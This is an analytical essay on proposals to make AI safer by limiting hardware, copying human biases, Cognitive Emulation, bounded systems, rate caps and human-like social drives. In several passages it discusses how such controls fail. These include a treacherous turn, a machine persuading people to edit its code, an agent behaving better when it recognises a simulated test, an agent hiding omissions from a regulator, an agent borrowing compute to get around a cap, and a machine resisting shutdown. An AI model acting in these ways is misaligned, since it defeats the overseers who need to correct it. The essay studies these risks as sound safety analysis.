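A machine with the wrong objective can do less harm if it is weak or slow. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) therefore proposed capping a machine's hardware at or below human levels and copying some human biases into its software. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from the London start-up Conjecture, proposed building AI systems out of reasoning steps that people understand, so that their builders would know in advance what the systems could do.

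### Capping the hardware

Trazzi and Yampolskiy write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. They use "artificial stupidity" to mean limits that designers deliberately add to bring a machine down to human ability. Video game designers already use it. They often make an enemy miss its first shot so that the player can see where the attack is coming from, but this only hides the program's ability to aim perfectly. For safety, the machine must actually lack abilities beyond the human level, so Trazzi and Yampolskiy start by limiting its hardware.

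| Resource | Proposed limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Never more than 10 GB, and preferably about 10 MB | The compressed text of English Wikipedia took up about 12 GB, and permanent access to so much knowledge might make the machine superintelligent. |
| Short-term store | Two or three pointers, each giving the location of an item in the main store | People can keep only a few items in mind. |
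| Recall | Slower than a person's, with no figure | Ordinary computer memory delivers about 10 GB a second. |
| Seeing | A delay that depends on the image | People need up to a tenth of a second for a complex image. |
| Choosing | A delay that grows with the complexity of the choice | People take longer over complicated choices. |
| Electricity | Some restriction, with no figure | An AGI without limits on its resources could become superintelligent. |

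The delay for choices follows Hick's law, a finding from psychology that can be written as

$$T = a + bH, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Here $T$ is the time a choice takes, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $p_i$ is the probability of option $i$. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain the choice is. With $n$ equally likely options it is $\log_2 n$, so eight options have an entropy of 3 and a million have about 20. If each unit of entropy added a fifth of a second, the machine would have to wait 0.6 seconds to choose among eight options and only four seconds to choose among a million. If the designers took the probabilities from the machine itself, a machine that was already certain what to do would have no extra wait.

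The storage caps have a weak basis. The 10 MB figure comes from Alan Turing's 1950 discussion of how much storage a computer would need to pass as human in a text conversation. Trazzi and Yampolskiy take him to have said that $10^7$ bits would be enough, which is actually 1.25 MB. But in the passage they quote, Turing expected the task to need no more than $10^9$ bits, and mentioned $10^7$ as an amount that engineers could build at the time. Estimates of the brain's capacity are little help either, since Turing's range ran from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits, and the estimates that Trazzi and Yampolskiy discuss are mostly at the upper end.

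The 10 GB cap would permit quite capable systems. Qwen3-8B, one of the small language models in the diagnosis experiment, has about 8 billion weights, which take up about 16 GB at two bytes each, a common format. Engineers can compress each weight to half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, and the model then needs about 4 GB. The cap would therefore allow a model that can hold a conversation and reason about thyroid disease. The 10 MB cap would exclude nearly everything that anyone would want to use, because it has room for only 5 million weights at two bytes each. That is enough for the network that Whittington and colleagues trained on coloured shapes, but even the tiny language model Pythia-70m would be 14 times too big.

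The short-term store would be a drastic change for a language model, which can consult thousands of earlier tokens at once. But a cap on the number of items doesn't limit how much each item contains, since one pointer could lead to a single fact or to a complete plan. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also allow 64 bits for each pointer, although 24 bits are enough to address any location in a 10 MB store, so a machine could pack eight addresses into three pointers.

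A cap on an AI's electricity would limit its computation only as long as hardware efficiency stayed the same. If a new chip did ten times as many operations for the same energy, the cap would allow ten times as much computation. The cap alone also would not make the system easier to interpret, unlike the energy penalties that researchers add during training.

### Fourteen human biases

Because hardware limits might not be enough, Trazzi and Yampolskiy suggest giving the machine 14 biases that psychologists have found in people. Some are meant to weaken the machine, and others to give it good intentions.

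| Bias | What people do | Hoped-for effect on an AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | Underestimate how long a task will take | It fails to plan a takeover. |
| Bandwagon effect | Adopt beliefs that many others hold | It picks up the values of the people around it. |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | It keeps finding reasons to help people. |
| Conservatism | Revise their beliefs too little | It keeps its original values. |
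| Courtesy bias | Give polite opinions in place of honest ones | It avoids offence and aggression. |
| Functional fixedness | See only the usual use of an object | It doesn't hack things or turn them into weapons. |
| Information bias | Seek information even when it can't affect the decision | It thinks more and makes fewer errors. |
| Mere-exposure effect | Like what is familiar | It becomes well disposed to people. |
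| Omission bias | Judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful inaction | It avoids bad actions. |
| Status quo bias | Prefer things to stay as they are | It prefers to change little or nothing. |
| Authority bias | Give extra weight to the views of authorities | It prefers conventional opinions to extreme ones. |
| System justification | Defend existing social arrangements | It doesn't promote revolution. |
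| Processing difficulty effect | Remember better what took effort to understand | It prefers careful arguments to simple, harmful actions. |
| Spotlight effect | Overestimate how much others notice them | It behaves equally well with little supervision. |

Many of these biases could just as easily do harm. Confirmation bias and conservatism preserve whatever beliefs and values the machine starts with, including bad ones. The bandwagon effect and authority bias make its behavior depend on which group it joins and whom it takes for an authority. A machine with the courtesy bias might withhold bad news that its operators need to hear.

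The planning fallacy is the strangest choice, because people who underestimate a job usually start it and overrun rather than give it up. A machine with the same fault might attempt a takeover that a better planner would have dismissed as too difficult, and a failed attempt could still kill people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy warn that some of the biases can lead to irrational behaviour and that designers must add them cautiously, but they don't explain how to make a bias take effect only when it helps.

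They would also either forbid the machine to rewrite its own code or encrypt the code to make rewriting harder. The machine might still persuade someone to change the code for it. They answer that a machine of at most human intelligence could not manipulate people well enough to do this. That is hard to accept, since ordinary fraudsters persuade people to hand over passwords every day.

Their monitoring suggestions are better. Designers could show supervisors which processes are running and how much computing power each task uses, and could prevent the machine from deleting its logs. The aim is to catch what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and under observation, then turns against its supervisors once it is strong enough. Logs that the machine can't delete are useful whether or not the machine resembles a person.

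### Three ways to exceed human ability

Trazzi and Yampolskiy borrow a distinction from Bostrom that reveals the main weakness of their caps. He describes three forms of superintelligence:

- **Speed superintelligence** does everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective superintelligence** consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many fields.
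- **Quality superintelligence** is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better.

A cap on hardware is meant to limit an AI's speed. Trazzi and Yampolskiy accept that a machine with limited hardware could work at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality. Evolution shaped the brain for particular tasks, and the brain's methods aren't necessarily the most efficient. A machine limited to the brain's number of operations per second, for which they cite an upper estimate of $10^{17}$, could therefore still be more capable than a human.

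For example, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes 999,999 additions, while the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the same answer, 500,000,500,000, in three operations. A cap of ten operations would stop the first method but not the second. People have also improved by finding better methods. A commenter on Conjecture's proposal pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented positional numerals, in which the 4 in 47 means forty. Their brains didn't have to change, so "human-level" is not a fixed amount of ability even for humans.

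AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, is a historical test of a cap on speed. StarCraft is played in real time, so a computer could gain a huge advantage just by giving orders faster than any human can. In 2019 AlphaStar played with delays and a restricted rate of action and still reached the game's top league. The restrictions slowed it down during a match but didn't limit how much it could practise beforehand. AlphaStar shows that a system can act at roughly a human pace and still beat nearly all human players, though one game with fixed rules can't show that speed caps fail everywhere.

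Limiting each machine also does little if there can be many of them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had exchanged messages with one another. If each agent could store 10 MB, 1,200 of them could hold 12 GB, the size of the Wikipedia text that the storage cap was meant to keep out. They would have to pass the text around in pieces, but computers do that quickly. To prevent this, designers would also have to cap the number of copies and the communication between them.

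A final problem is that a machine can use resources beyond its own hardware. With an internet connection, it can look things up instead of storing Wikipedia, and with money it can rent more computers. Trazzi and Yampolskiy recognise this, and assume that other limits, in software, will stop the machine from buying computing power online, upgrading its own hardware or becoming superintelligent in quality. Safety then depends mostly on those software limits, because the hardware caps work only if the machine can't get more resources from outside.

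The two authors add that their design works only if the first AGI comes from neural networks that imitate parts of the brain. They also warn that a ban on self-modification may conflict with letting people correct the machine, and that a machine may be unable to have general intelligence under such tight limits. They conclude that capping operations is insufficient, and that designers must define the machine's structure and algorithms precisely enough to be sure it performs tasks more slowly than people do. Designers would therefore have to understand how the machine works, which a cap alone does not require.

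### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture based its proposal on that understanding. It wanted systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It called the alternative "Magic", meaning computation that works although nobody knows why. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and so is much of human intuition. Conjecture aimed to use as little Magic as possible and to keep track of where it was used. It compared this approach to the programming language Rust, which normally guarantees that a program uses memory safely and requires programmers to mark any section without that guarantee as "unsafe".

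The plan was to emulate human reasoning, not the brain. Each step could run on a neural network or ordinary code, provided it gave the results a person's reasoning would give and nothing unexpected happened in the background. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) adds that the company would avoid uncapped scaling, autonomous agents and swarms of agents, build libraries of components for human-level tasks, and keep a person involved. In an insurer's claims system, for example, a language model might extract the date and the damage from a customer's letter. Ordinary code would then check the policy and calculate the payment, and an employee would approve it. The language model would be the only "Magic", or opaque computation, and the employee could check its output against the letter.

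Conjecture's test for such a system was whether it could take a person's place in any scheme that involves people without breaking the scheme or greatly changing how it behaves. Many banks, for example, have one clerk prepare a large payment and another approve it. If each clerk misses one fraud in ten, and their mistakes are independent, one fraud in a hundred gets past both. Two copies of the same program would probably miss the same frauds, so one in ten would get through. Each copy might be exactly as good as a clerk and stay within human-level limits, but replacing both clerks would make the safeguard useless, so the system would fail the test.

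Conjecture argued that a system limited to roughly human abilities would at least fail in familiar ways. People have long experience of where human thinking works tolerably well, and laws and institutions are designed for roughly human abilities. Conjecture did not claim that humans are "inherently aligned", meaning that they naturally have good objectives, and it expected human thinking to go wrong too if pushed far enough from ordinary conditions.

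The approach also would not stop a malicious or careless user. Conjecture said that success would replace the risk of misalignment, where a system pursues the wrong objective, with the risk of misuse. That would be a big improvement, but only if the builders could tell what each component would do. Neither of the company's two 2023 accounts of the approach reports a test of a working system.

### The critics and their replies

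Readers who commented on Conjecture's proposal complained most often that it lacked detail, and several asked for a concrete research path. One wrote that if researchers could simply set out to build humanlike systems without Magic, not much of the alignment problem would be left. Conjecture had said it was withholding technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. That may have been a good reason, but without those details outsiders could not judge whether the plan could work.

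Another objection came from a chess player with a rating of about 1400, who looks only a few moves ahead and was told that grandmasters don't look much further. Most of the skill is an intuition about which moves are good, which comes from practice and which nobody can fully put into words. A program that was good at chess for the same reasons would need a large amount of Magic. Without the Magic, people could understand the program, but it would no longer play as they do. Conjecture had already conceded that some Magic would be necessary, without estimating how much. Filling in forms may need very little, while scientific research could depend mostly on it.

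Critics also doubted that Cognitive Emulation could compete. One thought it would be harder than building AGI by the usual methods, because it resembled the hand-built AI that had failed before neural networks took over. Conjecture agreed that its approach was slower. It gave the example of chess, where Deep Blue needed a lot of specialised human work and was much weaker than AlphaZero, which is in some ways a simpler system. Another reader would have liked the project better seven years earlier and thought it now needed "huge miracles" to finish in time. Someone replied that a rival group had joined the race to sequence the human genome nearly seven years after it began, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. The comparison is only partly apt, because that group had a faster method and Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

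Companies could still adopt a slower method if they had a reason to prefer it. One commenter suggested finding out why Microsoft had released its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, and what would have persuaded it to release a more understandable system. Another argued that adding human-like minds to the economy would only give more brainpower to companies with the same bad incentives.

Several people objected that AIs could be copied and run faster than people. One commenter said that thousands of emulated minds running at such speeds could spend the equivalent of thousands of years planning an escape, but thought this less dangerous than it sounds if the minds kept something like human values. That reassurance doesn't fit Conjecture's argument, which relied on people being able to contain the systems and treated emotions and values as things that designers could largely leave out. A stronger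 reply was that engineers can read and edit every connection in an artificial mind, wipe its memory, restore an earlier version and run it through the same test thousands of times, none of which they can do to a human employee. But these are advantages of software in general, whether or not it is human-like.

By December 2024 Conjecture was presenting its approach as "Cognitive Software", and in March 2026 its chief executive, Connor Leahy, announced that the company was closing. Start-ups fail for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that the idea was wrong. But without a finished system, the critics' questions about cost and feasibility remain unanswered.

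### Limiting a system to its job

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, defends a related idea that does not limit AI to human-level ability. A bounded system may be far better than people at its job, as long as it lacks the abilities that would make it dangerous. One example is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It would need to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people or at the computer engineering that would let it copy itself to another machine. A person or an ordinary program would check each experiment before it went ahead.

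This answers the problem of competition better than Conjecture did, because companies could keep superhuman performance where it is most valuable. However, Mateusz mentions Cognitive Emulation only as a related idea and doesn't reply directly to its critics. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is already an example. It isn't human-like, but it has helped biologists a great deal and is not going to cause a catastrophe on its own.

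Useful and dangerous abilities often come together. Mateusz calls a field high-risk if it is hard to separate the two, and gives software engineering for life-critical systems as one example. The ability to find security holes is useful both for closing them and for breaking in. As evidence that an AI can have one ability without another, Mateusz noted that OpenAI's o1 could answer questions at the level of a doctoral student but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. That was true of models in early 2025, and Mateusz expected that such gaps might not last. Mateusz leaves open whether any set of abilities is both safe and powerful enough to bring the main benefits of superintelligence.

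Mateusz also distinguishes a model's abilities from those of the complete system around it. Adding tools can make a harmless model dangerous, while monitoring its output can make a capable one safer. A storage cap on the model alone would account for neither effect. The distinction also leads Mateusz to rule out Conjecture's plan to use its bounded systems to speed up research on making AI safe. Mateusz considers that field too poorly understood for anyone to set reliable bounds, and would hand over only the parts of the work that people can check.

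### Time to intervene

Caps are most useful when they give people time to notice a mistake and stop it. Suppose that $k$ copies of a system each take at most $r$ actions a minute, that no action can do more than $h$ of harm, and that operators need $t$ minutes to notice a problem and shut everything down. If the harms simply add up, the total can't exceed

$$k \times r \times h \times t.$$

If a payments program can make two transfers a minute of up to £500 each, and its operators need 30 minutes to stop it, they can lose at most £30,000. If it could make 10,000 transfers a minute, they could lose £150 million. A cap on speed is therefore worth having, because it limits the loss even if the program is brilliant and its objective is wrong. However, a thousand copies, each with the same cap, could lose £30 million.

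The right cap on a program's speed depends on the possible damage and on how quickly people can respond, rather than on how fast a human works. At two transfers a minute, about what a human clerk might manage, the program can lose £720,000 if nobody checks the accounts for 12 hours overnight, so the bank ought to choose a much lower rate. For calculations that can't hurt anyone, the bank could safely let the program run a million times faster than a clerk.

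The bank also has to enforce the cap from outside the program, for example on the server that carries out the transfers, because a program that controls its own speed limit can raise it. A speed limit offers little protection when a single action can be disastrous, so the bank should withhold permission for such actions or require a person to confirm them.

Even with a well-enforced cap, the program can partly control how long the operators take to respond. A program with the wrong objective might choose the transfers that look most like ordinary business, and the operators would then take days instead of half an hour to notice them.

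## Why can systems with the same limits behave in opposite ways?

Limits on memory, energy and thinking time determine which actions a system can take, and its objective determines which of those it chooses. For example, capping a payments program's speed limits how many transfers it can make, but doesn't affect whether the money goes to suppliers or to a thief.

### One budget, two objectives

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for what to do in each situation. A system with a limit picks the policy that solves

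$$\max_{\pi}\; U(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{cost}(\pi)\le B.$$

Here $U(\pi)$ is how well the policy serves the system's objective, $\mathrm{cost}(\pi)$ is the time, memory or energy it uses, and $B$ is the budget. (Resource rationality instead subtracts $\mathrm{cost}(\pi)$ from $U(\pi)$, but it doesn't specify $U$ either.) The budget limits which policies a system can use but doesn't rank them, so two systems with the same abilities and budget choose from the same set. If one has the objective $U$ and the other has $-U$, the first chooses the policy with the highest $U$ and the second chooses the one with the lowest.

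This is closely related to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises as the claim that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could devote itself to calculating the digits of π and never conclude that this was a waste of time. Everitt and colleagues infer that good goals will not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter. The formula suggests that being slow or forgetful won't give a system good goals either.

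Not every system has a goal in the ordinary sense. Everitt and colleagues report researcher Eric Drexler's view that very capable AI need not be an agent that plans to achieve something. The formula fits such a system less well, but its limits still leave several policies open, and its training or its users must determine which one it follows.

### An agent with time for one check

Suppose an AI agent prescribes drugs in a clinic. Before treating a patient it can run check A, which looks for a dangerous allergy, and check B, which finds out whether the patient's insurer will pay for a dearer drug. Check A averts an expected harm of 5, and check B earns an expected fee of 2. Each check costs 0.3 in time and computation. Compared with treating the patient at once, the agent's score is

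$$5wa + 2b - 0.3(a+b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are 1 for a check that the agent runs and 0 for one that it skips, and $w$ is the weight it gives to harm.

| Checks the agent runs | Score if it counts harm fully ($w=1$) | Score if it counts harm at one tenth ($w=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A, for the allergy | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| B, for the insurance | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Both | 6.4 | 1.9 |

The two agents have the same speed, knowledge and two options, but if there is time for only one check, the careful agent looks for the allergy and the careless one calls the insurer. The choice changes at $w=0.4$, where the agent values preventing the harm as much as the fee.

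If the careless agent has time for two checks, it runs both, because the net value to it is 1.9, compared with 1.7 if it skips the allergy check. It still values the allergy check at only 0.5, but that is more than the 0.3 subtracted for running it, and the check no longer displaces one with a higher net value. Loosening the limit therefore makes the agent safer and protects the patient, even though the agent's values haven't changed.

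This works only for agents that care about harm at least a little. If $w$ is below 0.06, the benefit of the allergy check doesn't justify its penalty, and the agent will skip it however much time it has. Raising the penalty can also make an agent skip the check. If the agent may run as many checks as it likes but the penalty for each rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the careless agent drops the allergy check and keeps the insurance one. The careful agent would keep checking for allergies until the penalty reached 5.

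### What the record reveals

Both agents can leave a record that anyone can follow. The careless agent's might read: "Checked insurance. Insurer will pay. Prescribed the more expensive drug." The record is true and in the right order. A supervisor who knows that the agent could have checked for an allergy instead, and what each check was worth, can work out that it gives harm less than 0.4 of its proper weight. That is a good reason to retrain or withdraw the agent. But the record only reveals the objective. Someone else has to read it and correct the objective, and the agent will keep skipping the allergy check until they do.

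The record also becomes less informative when the agent has more time. With two checks allowed, the careful and careless agents do the same things and write the same notes, so the supervisor can't tell them apart. A shortage of time exposes an agent's priorities. A developer could therefore test the agent on simulated patients with time for only one check, then allow it plenty of time with real ones. The test would fail if the agent recognised the simulation and behaved better in it.

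### Haste and error

The agents in the clinic know what each check is worth, but tight limits can also do harm by causing a well-intentioned system to make mistakes. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) reports a case of this in human eyesight. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine err, such as a photograph of a cat with a faint pattern added so that a neural network labels it a dog. People had generally assumed that such patterns did not affect human vision.

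The researchers made the patterns with ten image-recognition networks, after adding a layer to each that blurs the edges of a picture as the eye does. The patterns were visible on close inspection, but in most of the tests they changed no pixel by more than 32 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random black-and-white patterns. They pressed one of two buttons to say what they had seen, such as a cat or a dog.

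People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. In the sessions with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 participants were less accurate on the altered ones. Any added pattern might make a picture harder to see, so the researchers also tried the same patterns upside down. These lowered accuracy less, although the difference was only borderline for the pictures of spiders and snakes. Another test used slightly stronger patterns, with a limit of 40, and neither available answer was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the networks towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the answer that the pattern favoured more often than chance would predict.

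The altered pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time. The participants had no time for a second look, which works rather like a second check in the clinic. The time limit also made them resemble the networks more closely, in an undesirable way.

The experiment is narrow evidence. It limited how long people could look but gave them over two seconds to answer, so it didn't test hurried decisions in general. It also didn't compare a range of viewing times, though for one spider that people often took for a snake, the researchers compared brief with long viewing in an email survey of 13 participants. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing lets the brain use feedback between its visual areas, which the networks lacked. But they also say that people with unlimited time may be just as easy to fool with patterns designed for them.

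Language models can also do worse when their reasoning is cut short. Bürger and colleagues selected thyroid cases that a model could almost never diagnose without written reasoning, so a strict cap on reasoning would have made it fail on nearly all of them.

### People as evidence

Humans are the best evidence that systems with the same limits don't necessarily behave alike. A carer and a fraudster may both notice that an old man keeps forgetting the number for his bank card. They have similar working memories, think at similar speeds and need similar amounts of food. The carer helps him set up a safer way to pay, while the fraudster offers to look after the card in order to steal his money.

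*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) surveys ways neuroscience might make AI safer, and acknowledges that people are an odd model for a safe machine. It lists war, systematic bias, favouritism towards family and political allies, and frequent failures to cooperate across social boundaries. It also cites studies of identical twins, who can lead very different lives despite having the same genes.

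Nearly everyone has roughly the same limits, so the limits can't explain much of the difference between kind and cruel people. They might still contribute to what people have in common, for instance by making it hard for one person to do enormous damage alone. But almost everyone has also been shaped by some mixture of upbringing, social instincts, law and the need for other people's help, so it is hard to tell how much the limits contribute. A machine could have the same limits without any of these other influences.

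Law works partly by changing which policy pays best. Suppose a regulator fines the careless agent in the clinic whenever it finds that the agent has skipped the allergy check. If the regulator catches a fraction $q$ of cases and the fine is $f$, running only the insurance check is now worth $1.7 - qf$ on average, against 0.2 for the allergy check. The fine therefore changes the agent's choice if

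$$qf > 1.5.$$

If the regulator catches one case in ten, a fine of 16 is enough. If the agent learns to hide its omissions and the regulator catches only one in a thousand, the fine has to exceed 1,500. Either fine works only if the agent minds paying it. Mutual dependence has the same weakness. A doctor has a reason to treat patients well because she needs them to return and needs colleagues to refer new ones. An agent that needs neither lacks that reason.

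In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers whether decent behaviour would survive without such pressures. His reason for pessimism is that when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. A machine far more powerful than the people around it could think of lies with no realistic chance of discovery, and nothing would then hold it back. But he also worries about being caught in lies that nobody would mind, and he is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is sure he is right. So he thinks his real motive is pride in being honest, which doesn't depend on an audience.

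Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only in certain kinds of mind. The evidence for this is weak. His main historical example is Lee Kuan Yew, who he says stayed "pretty sane and humble" through 30 years in power in Singapore. Many people would dispute that description, and Byrnes notes that Lee's power was not absolute.

### A brain without the social drives

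Social instincts matter particularly for proposals to copy the brain, because a developer could copy the parts that make people clever without the parts that make them care about one another. Byrnes, in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, expects developers to do this. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 per cent of its volume, and a steering subsystem, which includes the brainstem and hypothalamus. The learning subsystem builds a model of the world and makes plans. The steering subsystem supplies rewards, which make some things feel good or bad in themselves. Together, the two produce goals such as getting out of debt.

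According to Byrnes, an artificial brain would need a few of the human drives to learn at all. Curiosity is probably one of them, at least early in training, but sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness are not. He cites high-functioning sociopaths, who understand language, science and other people well and can carry out elaborate plans. They can answer questions about what is honourable, but honour doesn't motivate them. Byrnes says that if a machine could do everything such a person can, everyone would call it generally intelligent.

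Building in the human social drives would therefore take extra work that a developer could skip, and Byrnes adds that nobody yet knows how the brain produces them. Developers would instead use whatever reward suited the job. Somebody who wanted a machine to make money, for example, would probably reward it for increasing a bank balance. That would work well until the machine became more capable and learned that it could also increase the balance by borrowing money or hacking the bank's website.

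The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins draws a more comforting conclusion from a similar picture of the brain. As Byrnes paraphrases him, an artificial cortex would have no goals of its own and would be no more dangerous than a map lying on a table. In terms of the formula, such a cortex has a budget and a list of policies but no $U$. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build a cortex and leave it idle. To make it useful, someone will have to add a source of motivation, and safety depends on what they add.

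The argument is convincing about what intelligence requires, but less convincing as a forecast. Byrnes bases his picture of sociopaths partly on a couple he knew well, and he accepts that sociopaths retain some social instincts. He is also writing about a future machine that learns as the brain does, from its own rewards. Language models begin by imitating what people have written, including a great deal about right and wrong, so expecting them to lack human restraint would need a separate argument. But sociopaths have all of the human limits and most of the human brain, which makes them a serious counterexample to the hope that a machine will be decent because its memory or learning method resembles ours.

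### Copying selected features

One response is to give the machine human motives as well. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, accept the orthogonality thesis as a useful warning against assuming that any intelligent machine will behave like a person. But under the thesis, intelligence and goals can vary independently without having to, so engineers are free to link them deliberately. Sarma and colleagues suggest basing a machine's goals on the emotional systems that people share with other mammals, then adding human social behaviour such as gift-giving, and finally the results of thousands of years of culture. A machine that started with this knowledge of human values might need fewer examples to learn the rest, and so make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

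Their list of mammalian systems includes rage and fear as well as care and play. Mineault and colleagues warn that a direct copy of the human brain would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths. Even a copy of an admirable person such as Gandhi might behave in unintended ways if the engineers got some physical detail wrong, or if the copy had experiences that Gandhi never had. Mineault and colleagues recommend copying only selected features, in particular the reliability of human perception, the capacity to cooperate, and theory of mind, which is the ability to work out what others think and want.

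Byrnes also favours being selective. In his notes on social drives he describes four rewards that he believes operate in people:

- **Sympathy** makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy.
- **Approval** makes it pleasant to think that a friend admires you.
- **Schadenfreude** makes it pleasant to think that an enemy is suffering.
- **Provocation** makes it pleasant to pick a fight with an enemy.

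Byrnes would keep sympathy and the desire for approval and leave out the other two. Either could go wrong on its own. A powerful machine with only sympathy might strap everyone to a table and drip heroin into their veins, since that would produce a lot of pleasure. Byrnes hopes the desire for approval would prevent this, because in people it develops into pride, respect for others' wishes and a habit of following social norms. But a machine with only that desire might brainwash people into admiring it. The machine would need both drives in the right proportions, and Byrnes says it is an open question what those are. It would also have to feel sympathy for the right things, since people sometimes feel none for a group they despise and plenty for a teddy bear.

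Features can also be harmful in one setting and useful in another. Theory of mind can help a nurse comfort a patient or a swindler choose a victim. In the team chess experiments by Hamade and colleagues, one program used its knowledge of a weak player's habits to set traps. *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable for the University of Southern California, raises the possibility of giving AI a sense of personal vulnerability. That might help a machine understand why people fear being hurt, but it might also give the machine a reason to resist being switched off.

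Selective copying is still much more promising than copying everything, or copying only the limits. But designers can't select features just because they are human-like, since rage is as human as care. They need an independent idea of which features are safe, and Mineault and colleagues likewise ask for well-defined safety objectives and empirical evidence to guide the selection. The selected features may also conflict with human limits. If people resist misleading pictures partly because they can look longer, a machine that copied human perception but had to decide in a fifteenth of a second would lose some of the reliability that made human perception worth copying.

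### What a limit can rule out

Limits do have one advantage that holds for every objective, including the worst. Shrinking a budget can only remove policies from the list of those a system can afford. If $H(\pi)$ is the harm a policy does, then for any smaller budget $B'\le B$,

$$\max_{\mathrm{cost}(\pi)\le B'} H(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\mathrm{cost}(\pi)\le B} H(\pi).$$

Shrinking the budget therefore never worsens the worst thing the system could do, but it may worsen what the system actually does, as it did in the clinic. If designers have no idea what a system's objective is, they should pay most attention to the worst it could do. If they are fairly sure its objective is roughly right, they should worry more about leaving it enough time to check its work.

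How much a smaller budget reduces the worst-case harm depends on the resources that harmful policies need. A machine might need a great deal of memory and computation to secretly copy itself to other computers, so a tight budget could rule that plan out. In the clinic, the most harmful policy is to treat the patient without checking for the allergy. Every budget permits this policy because it requires no checks, so a cap on checks removes only the safer policies.

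The clinic would do better to limit what the agent may do than how much it may think. Its software could block every prescription until the allergy check was complete. An agent with time for only one check would then have to choose the allergy check to be able to prescribe, whatever weight it gave to harm. This rule would work equally well on a careless doctor, and it doesn't make the agent more human-like.

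The guarantee also assumes that the budget stays at the level the designers set. Everitt and colleagues note that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including getting more resources. In the clinic, time for a second check is worth 1.7 to the careful agent, which would use it to call the insurer, and only 0.2 to the careless one, so the agent with the better objective has more to gain from getting around the cap. A clinic that catches its agent borrowing computing time therefore can't conclude that the agent is indifferent to its patients, though it should still stop the borrowing.

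## Does resembling people more closely produce better behaviour?

A system under human limits can still choose badly, so a developer might try to make it copy people's choices directly. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes the simplest version, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its appeal is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". If the user would never plot to seize power, an accurate copycat wouldn't either, and nobody has to define harm.

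Christiano thinks some obvious objections are less serious than they look. A person can't be in the position of a factory robot, but could operate the robot by remote control, and the copycat could learn from that. The person may be bad at the job, but the copycat could imitate a person who has another AI's help with the basic movements. He worries more that a machine usually can't do exactly what a person does, even when it is better than people in other ways.

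### A robot that copies only the failures

Suppose a robot has to learn to stack blocks by imitating a person who succeeds in 95 per cent of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the rest. The robot can stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can also knock the pile over almost exactly as the person does. A sensible owner would want it to stack the blocks slowly, even though the person never stacks them that way.

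A common way to measure how closely the robot imitates the person is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as the first departs from the second:

$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\Vert\,h)=\sum_x r(x)\,\ln\frac{r(x)}{h(x)}.$$

Here $r(x)$ is the probability that the robot does $x$, and $h(x)$ is the probability that the person does. If the robot always fails, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05)=\ln 20$, or about 3.0. If it ever stacks the blocks slowly, the formula divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The robot therefore minimizes the divergence by knocking over the pile every time.

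The result hardly changes if the person stacks slowly once in a thousand attempts. The divergence is no longer infinite, but the closest robot still fails 98 per cent of the time. Other measures of distance give different results.

| What the designer minimises | Which robot is best |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from robot to person | One that always fails |
| KL divergence from person to robot | None, since the divergence is infinite for every robot that can't stack quickly |
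| Total variation distance (half the sum of the differences in probability) | Any robot that fails at least 5 per cent of the time, including one that always fails |
| KL divergence, counting only whether the blocks end up stacked | One that stacks slowly 95 per cent of the time and fails 5 per cent |

Only the last measure produces a useful robot, and that is because the designer decided that speed doesn't matter. The same decision would be a mistake for a robot that catches falling vases. Even the useful robot could stack every pile, but it knocks over one in twenty because the person fails that often.

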